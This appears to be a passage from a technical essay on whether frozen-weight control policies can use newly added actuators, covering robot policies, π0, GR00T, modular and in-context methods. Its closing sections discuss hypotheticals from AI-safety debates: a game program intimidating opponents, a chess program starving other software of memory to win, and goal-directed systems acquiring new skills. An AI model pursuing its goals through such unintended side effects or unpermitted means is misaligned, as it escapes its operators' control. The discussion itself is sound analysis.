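Policies trained in the same way can also differ in how much they depend on a filter. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examined policies trained with a safety filter that steps in when a command would be unsafe. Some needed the filter to perform well after training, while others trained with identical settings but a different random seed did not. The paper calls the outcome a matter of chance. An engineer who removes the filter from one robot without trouble therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will cope as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that a policy relies too heavily on its shield if the shield is removed suddenly. It proposes applying the shield less and less often during training, so the method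 can't help a policy whose weights are already frozen.

These studies still differ from the case of the fork because the warehouse robot has no experience of lifting. The snake had turned left thousands of times before anyone removed the shield, and its network had learned what turning left usually does.

### How training suppresses a useless action

Unlike a blocked output, a dead output, which is connected to nothing during training, uses up a step each time the policy chooses it. Zabounidis and colleagues prove a theorem about such actions and use it to explain why training without a mask often goes badly. In their illustration, an agent walks down a corridor towards a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, and by the time the agent reaches the stairs, training has made the agent very unlikely to try the command.

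The proof assumes that every action starts with the same probability, and it proceeds in five steps:

1. In any state the agent visits, the average change to an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's choices. If a useless action is worse than that average, its advantage is negative and its logit falls. The paper assumes only that the action is worse than the best valid one, which does not guarantee this, because the policy's other likely choices may be worse still.
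2. The logit is the dot product of the last shared layer's activations and the action's own weights. Training lowers the logit by changing those weights, and the same weights apply in every state.
3. The logit therefore also falls in a state the agent has never visited, as long as the activations there overlap with a weighted average of those in the visited states. If the two were at right angles, the logit would stay the same.
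4. The changes to all *n* logits sum to zero in every state, so a fall in one comes with rises in others. By Jensen's inequality, the sum of their exponentials cannot drop below its starting value.
5. If *K* is the total fall of the useless action's logit in the unvisited state, these results combine into a limit on its probability there:

probability of the useless action ≤ exp(−K) / n

Craftax has 43 actions, so "descend" starts with a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023. A total fall of 5.45 lowers the limit to 0.0001. In the experiment without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell below 0.0001 within the first 50 million frames of a billion-frame run. In another Craftax run, which also trained the network to predict validity, it fell only below 0.001. In the MiniHack task, the probability of opening a door next to a closed one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

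The theorem is weaker than Zabounidis and colleagues' description of it. They describe the probability as falling exponentially with the number of training updates, but the formula is exponential in *K*. Each addition to *K* is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the additions shrink as the action becomes rare there, and the decline can slow greatly. The proof also treats the shared activations as fixed, although training changes them. The measured drop in "descend" is therefore the stronger evidence that suppression matters in practice.

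Many training algorithms include an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The first version of the paper uses this bonus to derive a minimum probability for a useless action. With the settings for the largest Craftax network and a maximum reward of 1 per step, that minimum is exp(−500,000), which is effectively zero. In the journal version, Zabounidis and colleagues call the bonus reactive because it does not directly protect actions in a state until the agent has visited that state.

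The Craftax agent could recover because it was still learning. After more than 100 million frames with the probability of "descend" below 0.01, it had reached enough ladders to learn what the command did. Its final score was 43.9, close to the 45.6 of the policy trained and tested with a mask. A robot with a frozen policy cannot recover this way. If its "lift" output had no effect during training, the logit fell in the same aisles where the robot now works, so the suppression does not depend on the third step of the proof. Once a technician connects the fork, the robot will tend to ignore it, even where lifting a pallet would earn a large reward.

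The same distinction applies to software permissions. Suppose an agent chooses from a fixed list of commands, and an administrator allows it to delete files after training. If the agent could try the delete command during training but got an error every time, each attempt wasted a step, and training pushed the command's probability towards zero. If a mask hid the command, training didn't directly lower its probability, which now depends on how the command's logit compares with the others. In both cases the agent has never deleted a file, so the administrator would have to check the training logs for failed attempts to tell which case applies.

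## What does a frozen controller do with a new motor or joint on a robot?

A motor output that has no effect doesn't waste a step, as choosing a useless action from a list would, because the network sends a command to every motor at every step. The robot can drive perfectly while the network sends meaningless commands to an unused output, and nobody will notice until a technician connects something to it.

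### What training leaves on an unused wire

Many policies for motors are *Gaussian*, meaning they draw each command from a bell curve with a standard deviation σ and a mean μ that the network computes from the observation.

Suppose the warehouse robot trained with two wheel motors and a third output that led nowhere. At one step the third output has μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, and the policy happens to draw a command of 0.5. If the trip then goes better than expected by 1, the gradient for μ is:

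1 × (command − μ)/σ² = 0.5/0.25 = 2

This raises μ and makes similar commands more likely. If the policy had drawn −0.5, the gradient would have been −2. Because the output isn't connected to anything, the trip was just as likely to go well after either command, and the two gradients cancel on average. The same holds for σ, so reward gives the output no gradient on average.

Single updates still move the output because each one depends on a few random draws. If every update shifts μ by 0.001 in a random direction, 10,000 updates will typically move it by about 0.1 and a million by about 1, which is full speed. The mean also depends on layers that the third output shares with the wheels, and training keeps changing those layers to improve the driving. The third output's mean can therefore differ from one aisle to the next for reasons unrelated to a fork.

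Two common additions to the reward do act on a dead output, and one is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a Gaussian is ln σ plus a constant, so the bonus pushes ln σ up by the same amount however large σ already is. The reward for driving limits σ on a wheel, since a robot with very noisy wheels misses its shelf, but nothing limits it on the dead output. If each update adds 0.001 to ln σ, σ grows from 0.5 to about 10 after 3,000 updates. The motor accepts commands only between −1 and 1, so with a mean of 0, about 92% of the draws would run a newly connected motor at full power in one direction or the other.

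An effort penalty works against this. Engineers often subtract a small amount from the reward, such as *k* times the square of each command, to discourage violent movement. The average penalty is k(μ² + σ²), which is smallest when μ and σ are both zero. If training also includes an entropy bonus with weight *c*, the bonus pushes ln σ up with strength *c* and the penalty pushes it down with strength 2kσ², so they balance when σ² = c/(2k). With c = 0.01, the spread σ settles at 1 if k = 0.005 and at 0.1 if k = 0.5.

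| Entropy bonus | Effort penalty | Mean of the dead output | Spread of the dead output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Drifts | Drifts |
| Yes | No | Drifts | Keeps growing |
| No | Yes | Moves towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Moves towards 0 | Settles near √(c/2k) |

The engineers chose *c* and *k* to make the robot explore and drive smoothly, but those values now also determine whether the fork twitches or thrashes. A penalty on the electrical power that the motors draw has no effect on a dead output, because a disconnected wire draws none. Some policies keep the spread constant, so an entropy bonus cannot widen it. *MetaMorph* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022) does this for a family of simulated walking robots. If the engineers run the finished robot on its means alone, the spread has no effect and only the drift in μ remains.

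Even a mean of exactly 0 may move the fork. Zero stops the fork if the output sets its speed, but raises it halfway if the output sets its position, with −1 for the floor and 1 for the top.

Adding the output by hand after training avoids the drift, and the best starting weights for a new motor are zeros. The average of the old weights, a sensible default for a list of actions, would make the fork copy the wheels. When both wheels get 0.6, the fork would also get 0.6 and rise as the robot drives. Zeros give the fork's command a mean of 0 in every state. They also leave the old motors' commands unchanged, because a Gaussian policy has no softmax across motors.

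### How a new limb upsets the old motors

So the wheels get the same commands as before for a given observation. But the robot's body has changed, so those commands may have different results. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (Xiong, Beck and Whiteson, 2023) points out that an animal's tail can strongly affect how it moves even if the rest of its body stays the same.

A simple balancing robot shows how this can go wrong. It stands on two wheels, and at each step gravity increases its tilt by 20%. The wheels reduce the tilt by the command times the motor's *gain*, which is 1 in training. If the controller commands *K* times the current tilt, then:

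next tilt = (1.2 − gain × K) × current tilt

The robot recovers if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1. Consider a gentle controller with K = 0.8 and a fast one with K = 1.2. From a tilt of 10°, the gentle one goes to 4°, then 1.6°, then 0.6°, and the fast one is upright after a single step. A technician then replaces or rewires the motor:

| Motor | Gain | Gentle controller | Fast controller |
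|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.4, recovers | 0, recovers |
| Half strength | 0.5 | 0.8, recovers | 0.6, recovers |
| Double strength | 2 | −0.4, recovers | −1.2, falls |
| Disconnected | 0 | 1.2, falls | 1.2, falls |
| Reversed | −1 | 2.0, falls | 2.4, falls |

With the doubled motor, the fast controller turns 10° into −12°, then 14.4°, then −17.3°, and passes 30° on the seventh step. It makes the correction it learned, but the stronger motor overshoots, and each further correction overshoots by more. The gentle controller also overshoots, but by less each time. A reward for quick recovery would have favoured the fast controller, and a test with the original motor would have shown that it was better without revealing the growing overshoots.

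How well a frozen controller copes depends on the change, so the gentle controller is not always safer. Suppose a heavy limb on top of the robot makes gravity increase the tilt by 90% per step instead of 20%. With the gentle controller, the tilt is multiplied by 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1 each step and the robot falls. With the fast one, it is multiplied by 0.7 and the robot recovers.

An idle limb on one side can instead make the robot lean. Suppose its weight adds 3° of tilt at every step. With the gentle controller, the next tilt is 0.4 times the current one plus 3°, so the robot settles at a constant lean of 5°. The controller's formula works as well at 5° as at any other angle, but a neural network learns its response only from the tilts that occur in training. If those never exceeded 4°, its command at 5° could be well off, which would tilt the robot further and produce an observation even less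 like those in training. A limb that receives arbitrary commands also pushes the robot at every step, which makes such states more likely. Because each command affects the next observation through the robot's body, nobody can predict the result from the new output alone.

### Tests with altered motors

Gupta and colleagues tested a small change to the motors. They trained one policy to control 100 simulated robots, each with a spherical head, its own arrangement of cylindrical limbs and around 16 motorised joints. The robots earned reward for moving forward on flat ground, on rough ground or among obstacles. They then ran the policy, without further training, on 400 altered robots, four for each original, after multiplying the *gear* of the motors by factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The gear sets how much torque a command produces, so it corresponds to the gain in the balancing example.

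The policy did considerably better on the altered robots than two alternatives, a graph neural network and a version of the same policy that received no description of the robot's body. Gupta and colleagues report scores from a single training run, and only as a bar chart. Both balancing controllers would also have passed a test in this range, since their multipliers stay between −0.24 and 0.56. Success at 20% above or below normal strength is therefore weak evidence of how a controller would handle a motor that is twice as strong or runs backwards.

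Unlike the warehouse robot, the policy also received a description of every limb and joint, including the motor's gear, so it could adjust its commands to the change. The version without this description scored low on the altered robots, but it had never learned to control the varied training robots properly, so the missing information is not the only possible cause.

The researchers also varied the joints' damping, which resists movement, and their armature, the inertia of the motor's rotor. These tests are more informative about unfamiliar motors because both properties change how a joint responds to a command. All the training robots had the same damping and armature, yet the policy again outperformed both alternatives, which Gupta and colleagues call surprising. Changes to the joints' range of movement were harder for the policy. The new ranges overlapped the old ones by at least half,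 but performance dropped, probably because some robots needed a different gait.

The largest loss came from changing the order in which the network receives the limbs, with the robots themselves unchanged. The sequence starts at the head and follows each branch to its end before going on to the next. Where two branches start at the same depth, either can come first. When the researchers used the opposite order, performance fell by about 75%. This changes the inputs, so it differs from swapping two motors' wires, but it shows how far a policy can depend on an ordering that has no physical meaning.

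Adding a limb to an early branch moves every later limb one place down the sequence, so a policy that depends on the order could lose control of legs that have not changed. Training with the order shuffled removed this weakness in Gupta and colleagues' policy. Another remedy may be to drop the set of numbers that the network learns for each place in the sequence, because without them this kind of network largely ignores the order. Gupta and colleagues found that these numbers improved performance significantly, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that they helped little in controlling varied bodies.

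### Padded outputs in π0

Like its successor π0.5, the robot model π0 has more outputs than smaller robots need. Each command in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) has 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that moves up and down. The UR5e, a single arm with a gripper, uses seven of them, and the other 11 are zeros in its training data.

Learning from demonstrations instead of reward changes what happens to an unused output. π0 uses *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a command in ten small steps. The network learns which way to move the noise so that it ends at the recorded command. For a padded output the recorded value is always 0, so if the noise starts at 0.8, the right correction is −0.08 at each step. In reinforcement learning the gradient for an unused output averages to zero, but here the output has a definite target, provided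 that the training error counts the padded positions. Black and colleagues' formula for that error covers the whole command vector. In PDRVLA, by contrast, the outputs that a robot doesn't support get no target from its recordings.

The commands a newly connected motor would receive depend on which robots used the same model output in training. If an engineer adds a second UR5e arm to a UR5e, the result is a two-armed robot that Black and colleagues also used to train π0. About 88% of the time steps in their own recordings come from robots with two arms. The camera images and joint readings would resemble those recordings, and the model might well start using both arms.

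None of the seven robot configurations that Black and colleagues list has a lifting torso, and none uses more than 17 numbers. Unless the public recordings they added include such a torso, the model's training data contains only zeros after the 17th position, so the model would probably send values near zero to the new motor. If the motor treats zero as "stop", the torso stays idle. If it treats zero as a height, the torso moves to that height and stays there, and the arms have to work from the resulting shoulder level whether or not it suits the task.

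Black and colleagues' tests of π0 without fine-tuning don't show whether it can control a new motor or joint, because all five tasks came from the training data and none involved connecting a motor to a padded output. The tasks included folding a shirt and clearing a table, with ten trials each. The model was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier version of the table task. Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0, says the base model is designed for fine-tuning but can be used without it for tasks already in the training data. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), which applies π0 to a soft robot, attributes π0's ability to control different rigid robots without fine-tuning to its varied training data. Black and colleagues' results support that claim only for robots in the training data.

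### Reserved modules in GR00T

NVIDIA's GR00T models have a separate small network for each type of robot. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), this network converts the robot's joint readings and commands to a common size, and a large shared network does the remaining processing. A robot that was not in the training data has no small network of its own, so NVIDIA's software provides a spare one labeled "new embodiment". *Post-Training Isaac GR00T N1.5 for LeRobot SO-101 Arm*, a tutorial for a small hobby arm, uses this label because the model's original training included no data from that arm or its predecessor. The spare network presumably has no useful training until the user trains it.

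Filling such a module with zeros would make the robot jerk at random. GR00T N1 also uses flow matching, which starts with random noise and corrects it step by step into a command. With zeros in the final layer, the network would make no corrections, and the command would be the original noise. In a Gaussian policy, the same zeros would keep the mean at 0. Random weights would add arbitrary corrections to the noise.

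Park, Kee and Oh (2025), in *Modality-Augmented Fine-Tuning of Foundation Robot Policies for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation*, tested GR00T N1.5 on a robot it didn't fit, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 28 joints in its arms and hands. The task was to put an apple in a bowl. Without fine-tuning, the policy never succeeded. After fine-tuning on 5,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 48% of the time, and the average squared error of its commands on recorded examples fell from 0.357 to 0.032.

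Fine-tuning left the vision and language parts frozen and, according to Park and colleagues, updated only the modules that translate between the shared network and the robot. This suggests that the translation was a major cause of the failure, since much of the rest of the model was good enough once the translation worked. But the paper doesn't state which module the robot used before fine-tuning. It may have been a spare one or one trained for another humanoid, the Fourier GR1, which has 26 arm and hand joints. The success rates also don't fit the 20 trials per task that the paper describes, because 20 trials can only give multiples of 5%, but the gap between never succeeding and succeeding about half the time is too wide for this to matter much. The success rates don't show whether the failing robot's arms hung still or swung, which matters for safety.

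The result also comes from only one version of the model. NVIDIA lists the G1 among the robots used to train the next version, N1.6, so it may do better on the same task.

In its instructions, NVIDIA assumes that users will fine-tune GR00T for new hardware. *Isaac GR00T*, a course page for N1.6, recommends 50 to 200 demonstrations per task and two to eight hours of training, after which the weights stay frozen while the robot runs. *GR00T N1.7 FAQ*, for the version that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, suggests about 100 recorded movements for picking up and placing objects in fixed locations and 2,000 or more for humanoids with many joints. A reply in *Using off‑the‑shelf VLA models in Isaac Sim without fine‑tuning*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that users can run GR00T without further training, but warns that results vary with the robot and recommends starting with a type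 the model has already been trained on.

According to the FAQ, no openly available model of this kind works perfectly on a new robot without fine-tuning. *LAP* (2026) reports control of new robots with no additional training. Both can be true, because a model can control an unfamiliar robot usefully but imperfectly.

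## When can a policy with fixed weights control a new actuator competently?

Models like GR00T usually need fine-tuning on a new robot because the part that translates between model and robot hasn't been trained for it. Some policies avoid this by controlling a new actuator with the same weights they use for others. A policy for a walking robot can run the same small network once for every limb, so an extra limb only needs one more run. A policy that chooses from a list of actions can score each action from its description, or find out what an action does by trying it. None of these policies needs retraining before it can use a new actuator, but how well it controls the actuator depends on what its training covered.

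### One network for every limb

Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies*, built simulated robots out of identical limbs. Each limb is a cylinder with a motor at one end, and limbs can join magnetically and separate again. The researchers used a *modular policy*, which applies one network with one set of weights to every limb. At each step it works from the tips of the body inwards:

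1. A limb at a tip has nothing attached to it. Its network receives the limb's own sensor readings, such as its position, its speed and whether it touches the floor. Where messages from other limbs would go, it receives zeros.
2. The network outputs the torques for the limb's motor, a decision about joining or separating, and a message of 32 numbers.
3. The next limb inwards receives the sum of the messages from all the limbs attached to it, along with its own sensor readings. The same network computes its commands and its message.
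4. This continues until the last limb has its commands.

When a limb is added at a tip, the network runs one more time, for that limb, and the neighbouring limb receives a message from it instead of zeros. Messages are summed, so the neighbour's input stays the same size however many limbs are attached. The new motor therefore gets its commands from trained weights, and no new weights need to be initialised.

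Training always used six limbs, which lay separately on the ground at the start of each episode. In one task, the reward was the height of the body's highest point, so the limbs learned to build a tower. In another, it was the distance travelled. Pathak and colleagues then changed the number of limbs without further training and averaged the scores over 50 episodes:

| Task | 6 limbs, as in training | 12 limbs | 4 limbs |
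|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 17,518 | 19,796 (113%) | 10,839 (62%) |
| Standing up in wind | 18,423 | 15,351 (83%), in stronger wind | Not reported |
| Moving forward | 8.71 | 5.47 (63%) | 6.64 (76%) |

The scores for standing up can mislead, because a tower's maximum height depends on how many limbs it has. Four limbs can reach two-thirds as high as six, so if the score is proportional to height, 62% is close to the maximum. (The paper's table labels this test as half the limbs, which would be three, but the text says four.) Twelve limbs can reach twice as high as six, but they scored only 13% more. The policy may have left some of the 12 out of the tower, since limbs can stay separate. The extra limbs clearly didn't ruin the policy's control, but it made poor use of them.

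The paper has no scores for a conventional policy in these tests because that policy could not run. It takes readings from all six limbs at once and has outputs for exactly six, so Pathak and colleagues had to retrain it for four. The retrained network, which controlled a fixed chain of four limbs, scored 7,356 for standing up, and the modular policy beat it without retraining. But the conventional network had trained badly even on six limbs, where it scored 5,351, and it performed well only with three or fewer. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a single large network is hard to train on this task.

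The number of limbs stayed the same throughout training, but the bodies they formed changed. The limbs acted alone at first, then joined in groups of two and three, and later formed larger bodies. By the end, the network had controlled limbs at the tip and in the middle of bodies of several sizes. Pathak and colleagues think this gradual growth is why the policy worked on new bodies.

These limbs could also choose a body that was easy to control. *One Policy to Control Them All* (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020) used fixed bodies instead. These were two-dimensional versions of standard simulated robots, including a walker, a humanoid and a cheetah, with variants made by removing limbs. The walker had 12 variants. One modular policy trained on about 80% of the variants and then had to move the rest.

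Huang and colleagues found that messages had to travel in both directions, from the tips to the torso and back. With messages in only one direction, the policy partly learned to move walkers with four to seven limbs but failed on those with two or three. A two-limb walker has to hop, so its leg needs different commands from the same leg on a walker that strides. Two-way messages also gave the best results on the unseen variants, but these closely resembled the training bodies, because each was a trimmed version of the same original.

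### Tests on less familiar bodies

More recent studies use the set of varied robots on which Gupta and colleagues tested altered motors. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues trained on 100 of these robots and kept 70 with different body plans for the final test. They gave each limb a memory of its own past observations and commands, using the same memory network for every limb.

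The memory helps because a description of a robot's parts leaves out facts that matter for control, such as how strongly one limb's movement disturbs another. The policy can infer these facts from the results of its earlier commands. Each memory starts at zero in every episode, so the policy must infer them again for each robot while its weights stay fixed. Engwegen and colleagues report a substantial improvement on unseen robots in four environments. Giving one of the older policies a fixed stretch of recent history did not produce similar gains.

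The policy in *RecMorph* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the limbs in an order that follows the body's branches and passes information along the list in both directions. This brings back the dependence on limb order that Gupta and colleagues found in their own policy. When Rao and colleagues swapped branches in the list without changing the robots, their policy lost 61% to 64% of its return. When they trained it with an order that varied between episodes, it lost only 4% to 7%. They did just two training runs of each kind, but the difference in losses is large.

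The policy also learned to control bodies of up to 30 limbs, compared with 12 in the main experiments, by training on those larger bodies. The paper's abstract describes this as generalisation, but the experiment doesn't test whether a policy trained on 12 limbs could control 18 more. In another experiment, one policy controlled two real four-legged robots, the Unitree Go1 and Go2, in 40 trials without a fall. Both robots have 12 motors in the same arrangement, so the policy never had to control an additional motor.

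A modular policy would help the warehouse robot only if the new actuator did roughly the same kind of job as the old ones. If the robot had trained with a shared network for its wheels, a technician could add a third wheel and run the network once more to control it. If the technician connected the network to the fork instead, the fork would receive commands suited to a wheel.

### Choosing an action from its description

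A policy can handle more varied actions if it uses a description of each one. Jain and colleagues designed a policy that scores each action from a description computed from recordings, so a new action needs no new weights.

Jain and colleagues tested this mainly in a physics puzzle with 2,111 tools, such as ramps, trampolines and cannons. The policy has to guide a ball to a target by choosing a tool and where to put it. To describe each tool, the researchers recorded how a test ball moved when it hit the tool from various directions and at various speeds. They did this outside the puzzles, so the recordings show what a tool does but not when it is useful. The policy learned when tools are useful by training on the puzzles with about half of the tools, and the final test used only tools that were new to it.

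The policy outperformed the alternatives on new tools. In one alternative, an ordinary policy picks a familiar tool, and a program replaces it with the new tool whose description is most similar. This method did well with the training tools and poorly with new ones. Two tools can have similar descriptions overall but differ in the one property that matters for a puzzle, and the method doesn't identify that property.

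In one version of the puzzle, policies trained from scratch with the new tools needed about three million steps to match what Jain and colleagues' policy did immediately. An ordinary trained policy with a new final layer needed more than one million.

How the policy was trained mattered as much as its design. In each episode, it could choose only from a random subset of the training tools, which kept it from relying on the same few tools for every solution. When all the training tools were always available, the policy did better in training but worse with new tools. An entropy bonus also usually helped.

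Some failures came from the descriptions. For example, the policy sometimes placed a conveyor belt as if it ran the other way. Jain and colleagues suggest that more recordings would help. For the warehouse robot, someone would have to record the fork carrying loads that vary in weight and height, because the policy can only account for what the recordings show.

### Finding out what an action does by trying it

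A policy with memory doesn't need recordings if it is allowed to experiment. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) builds on a method called Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network on the complete records of other programs as they learn, from their poor first attempts to their later successes. The network learns to predict the next action from the history of observations, actions and rewards. On a new task, its choices improve as its own history grows, just as the recorded programs' choices did. This improvement without any change to the weights is called *in-context learning*.

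The original network has one output per action, so it has no outputs for added actions. Its performance dropped even when Sinii and colleagues only reordered the existing actions, because it had learned a fixed meaning for each output.

Their version, Headless-AD, removes that output layer. It works as follows:

1. A program gives each available action a random *code*, which is a list of numbers. Each code has length one, and all the codes are at right angles to one another.
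2. The network receives the codes of all the available actions, followed by the history so far, in which each past action appears as its code.
3. The network outputs a list of numbers as long as a code. An action's score is the dot product of this output and the action's code, and softmax can turn the scores into probabilities.

During training, the program draws new codes at every update, so the network can't memorize that a certain code means "north" and can only learn to look through the history for what happened after each code. The codes stay the same throughout when the trained network is in use.

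Suppose the codes have four numbers and there are three actions, with codes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). If the network outputs (2, 0, 1, 0), the scores are 2, 0 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%. A fourth action can take the code (0, 0, 0, 1) without any new weights. The network receives that code as input and can raise the fourth number in its output to make the action more likely. A fifth action would not fit, because at most four codes of this length can all be at right angles to each other. The length of the codes therefore limits how many actions the policy can handle.

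Sinii and colleagues first tested Headless-AD on *bandits*, imaginary slot machines with several arms. Each arm pays out with its own fixed probability, and the player has to find the best one by pulling them. The training records came from machines with 4 to 20 arms, played by a standard method called Thompson sampling, which favours arms in proportion to their chance of being the best. On a scale where random play scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, the frozen network got these results:

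| Arms | Headless-AD | Without the list of available codes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.55 |

The network matched the method it had learned from, even with two and a half times as many arms as in training. The right-hand column shows how much it depended on being given a list of the available actions. Without the list, it could still find an arm's code after pulling that arm, but it had no direct way to select an arm it had not yet pulled.

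The second test was a grid with a hidden target square. Each action was a sequence of three moves, such as up, up and left. Each move could be one of four directions or a pause, so there were 125 possible sequences. The network trained on records that used 50 of them. Sinii and colleagues then tested it with the other 75, with all 125, and with several other selections. It succeeded 87% of the time on average, and did about as well with new sequences as with familiar ones.

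In both tests the new actions closely resembled the old ones. An extra arm differs from the others only in how often it gives a reward, and a new sequence consists of familiar moves. The list of actions also stayed the same throughout each test, so the results don't show how the network would respond if an action appeared halfway through, after a long history without it.

A warehouse robot of this kind would need to receive rewards while it worked, because the history includes them. Many robots have a reward only in training, where the simulator can compute it. The robot would also have to try the fork to learn what it does. Sinii and colleagues warn that their model might carry out harmful actions before it learns that they are inappropriate. A bad lift could bring down a shelf, which is more serious than wasting a turn on a slot machine.

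### Language-model agents

Software agents built on language models have both a description of each tool and a memory of recent calls. An administrator adds a tool by putting its name, purpose and inputs into the text that the model reads. The model calls the tool by writing its name and inputs, and a separate program carries out the call. Even if the name is new, the model writes it with word fragments that already have trained outputs, as GPT-2 originally did with "Frodo". Any result or error message goes back into the text, so the model can correct its next call while its weights stay fixed. An agent that has never deleted a file may therefore do so correctly the first time it is given the command, especially if its training text included many similar commands. The agent with a fixed list of commands, by contrast, may have a "delete" output that has had no useful training. The language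 model can still misuse a tool if the description is wrong or leaves out a side effect.

### How far from the training examples?

All of these policies trained with varied actuators or actions and learned a rule that applied across the variations, but how far that rule extends is an open question. Jain and colleagues tested this by making the test tools less and less like the training tools. Performance fell gradually as they increased the difference in angle between each test tool and the most similar training tool, and also as they raised the share of new tools among those available. They then tested classes of tool that were absent from training, such as fans and conveyor belts. The policy still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, but the gap between its training and test performance was larger than before.

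The decline was much steeper in a study of humanoid robots that have fallen over. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) trained one policy to get seven simulated robots back on their feet. The robots are 0.48 to 0.81 metres tall and weigh 2.8 to 7.9 kilograms. The policy is an ordinary network, without a module for each limb, and receives no description of the robot. It sends every robot the same five commands, for the shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles. The study therefore tests how well a policy can use familiar commands when the body is different, as when a new limb changes a robot's weight and balance. It doesn't involve an additional actuator.

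Spraggett trained the policy on six robots at a time and tested it on the seventh, with ten training runs for each combination. The policy got a robot called Wolfgang to stand in 72% of attempts, but the success rates for the other six were between 17% and 42%. Testing only on Wolfgang would therefore have given a far too favorable estimate of the policy's performance. Wolfgang's success rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

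The choice of training robots mattered more than their number. With one training robot, the policy succeeded on Wolfgang 37% of the time, and with four well-chosen ones it succeeded 86% of the time. The abstract quotes the 86%, which is the best result from several training sets on the easiest unseen robot. Adding two more robots that were hard to control lowered the success rate slightly. When Spraggett trained on three robots with extreme proportions and none in between, the policy succeeded at most 16% of the time. Those three were more varied than many of the other sets, but the test robots' proportions lay in the gaps between them.

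This suggests checking how closely the training examples surround the new actuator, as well as how many there were. If the warehouse robot's policy had trained with descriptions of hundreds of driving moves, of different lengths and directions, it would probably make good use of a new diagonal move between north and east. Lifting would still be unlike anything in its training, and a good recording of the fork would not change that. To prepare the policy for a fork, the engineers would have had to train it with other lifting tools, on tasks that needed them, before freezing the weights.

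## Would a frozen policy use a new actuator to pursue its goal?

Suppose the warehouse robot stops at a closed barrier and raises its new fork, which pushes the barrier up and opens the aisle. The robot may have raised the fork to open the aisle, because an open aisle makes the trip shorter. Or its "lift" output may score highest when a barrier fills the camera image, in which case the aisle opened by luck.

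An engineer can tell the two apart by sending the next delivery to a shelf on the near side of the barrier, where lifting the fork doesn't help. A robot that merely reacts to barriers will lift the fork again, while one that uses it as a means of making deliveries will leave it down.

### Why an ordinary policy only sends commands

There is a good argument that if an ordinary policy is given a hand-made fifth output, any success it has with that output is luck. The frozen robot doesn't use a reward to pick actions. Its tendency to reach the right shelf comes from the weights that produce the four driving commands, and training never linked "lift" to a reward.

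The robot could still use the fork sensibly if it could predict what lifting does. But a policy can map the view of an aisle to "north" without predicting what happens next, because training only required that going north lead to high reward in such aisles. A network that predicts Q-values doesn't provide that prediction either, because a Q-value forecasts total reward, not the state that follows.

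This argument doesn't apply to policies that learn about a new action from a description or from a memory of its effects. It also doesn't settle whether some ordinary networks learn to make predictions during training.

### Why AlphaGo never threatens its opponent

In online discussions of AI safety, people have argued over why AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, never tries to spell out a death threat with its stones. Every move it would need is legal, and a frightened opponent might resign.

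One answer is that AlphaGo would not, because its model of the game contains no human psychology. The model represents stones surrounding territory and capturing other stones, but not an opponent who can fear for their life. More computing power would only make AlphaGo search the same model more deeply, and a larger board with room for longer messages wouldn't add psychology to it either.

Others in the discussion objected that AlphaGo's training, more than the kind of program it is, explains why it doesn't intimidate opponents. It learned from strong human players' games and from games against itself, and neither source rewards intimidation. If it had trained against an accurate simulation of a human, it might well have learned to intimidate, especially if the simulated person never adapted. Someone suggested testing this by adding a cheat code that makes a program win at once if its stones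 spell "I WIN", then seeing which training methods discover it. Somebody also doubted that AlphaGo's search method would ever find such a message, since the stones bring no benefit until the last letter is in place.

Despite these objections, the original point still holds for a frozen program. AlphaGo had ample practice at placing stones, but it couldn't use them for an effect that its training never included. The warehouse robot is even less prepared to use its fork, because it has never practiced moving it or experienced its effects.

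A similar dispute concerns chess programs, which have no command for shutting down other software. In a hypothetical case, a program's search fills the computer's memory, and the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program can then examine more positions and win more games, so training might favour play that causes this, even though the program has no representation of the other software. A simple memory limit would prevent this. Without one, training could turn a side effect of the program's play into a way to win, even though nobody had added an output.

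### Does every new output have to be learned separately?

Another exchange was about how a system that starts with only a robotic arm might come to fly drones or trade stocks. One participant suspected that each new kind of output takes a lot of computation to master, because the ability to act is separate from intelligence. Another replied that a system with long-term goals will very probably learn any useful skill that its design doesn't rule out, just as a person who needs a forklift learns to drive one, perhaps slowly, or builds an autopilot for it.

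Both positions can be right, because the reply assumes a system that can still learn. The frozen robot with five outputs has nowhere to store what it finds out about its fork. A language-model agent with equally fixed weights could read the fork's manual, keep notes on failed lifts and write a control program. It would still have to learn, but it would store what it learned in its notes and code. Fixed weights are therefore a poor reason to expect such an agent to leave a new actuator unused.

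### A planner can choose an action it has never taken

A planner compares the predicted results of its actions, so to evaluate "lift" it needs only a prediction of the state after lifting and an estimate of that state's value.

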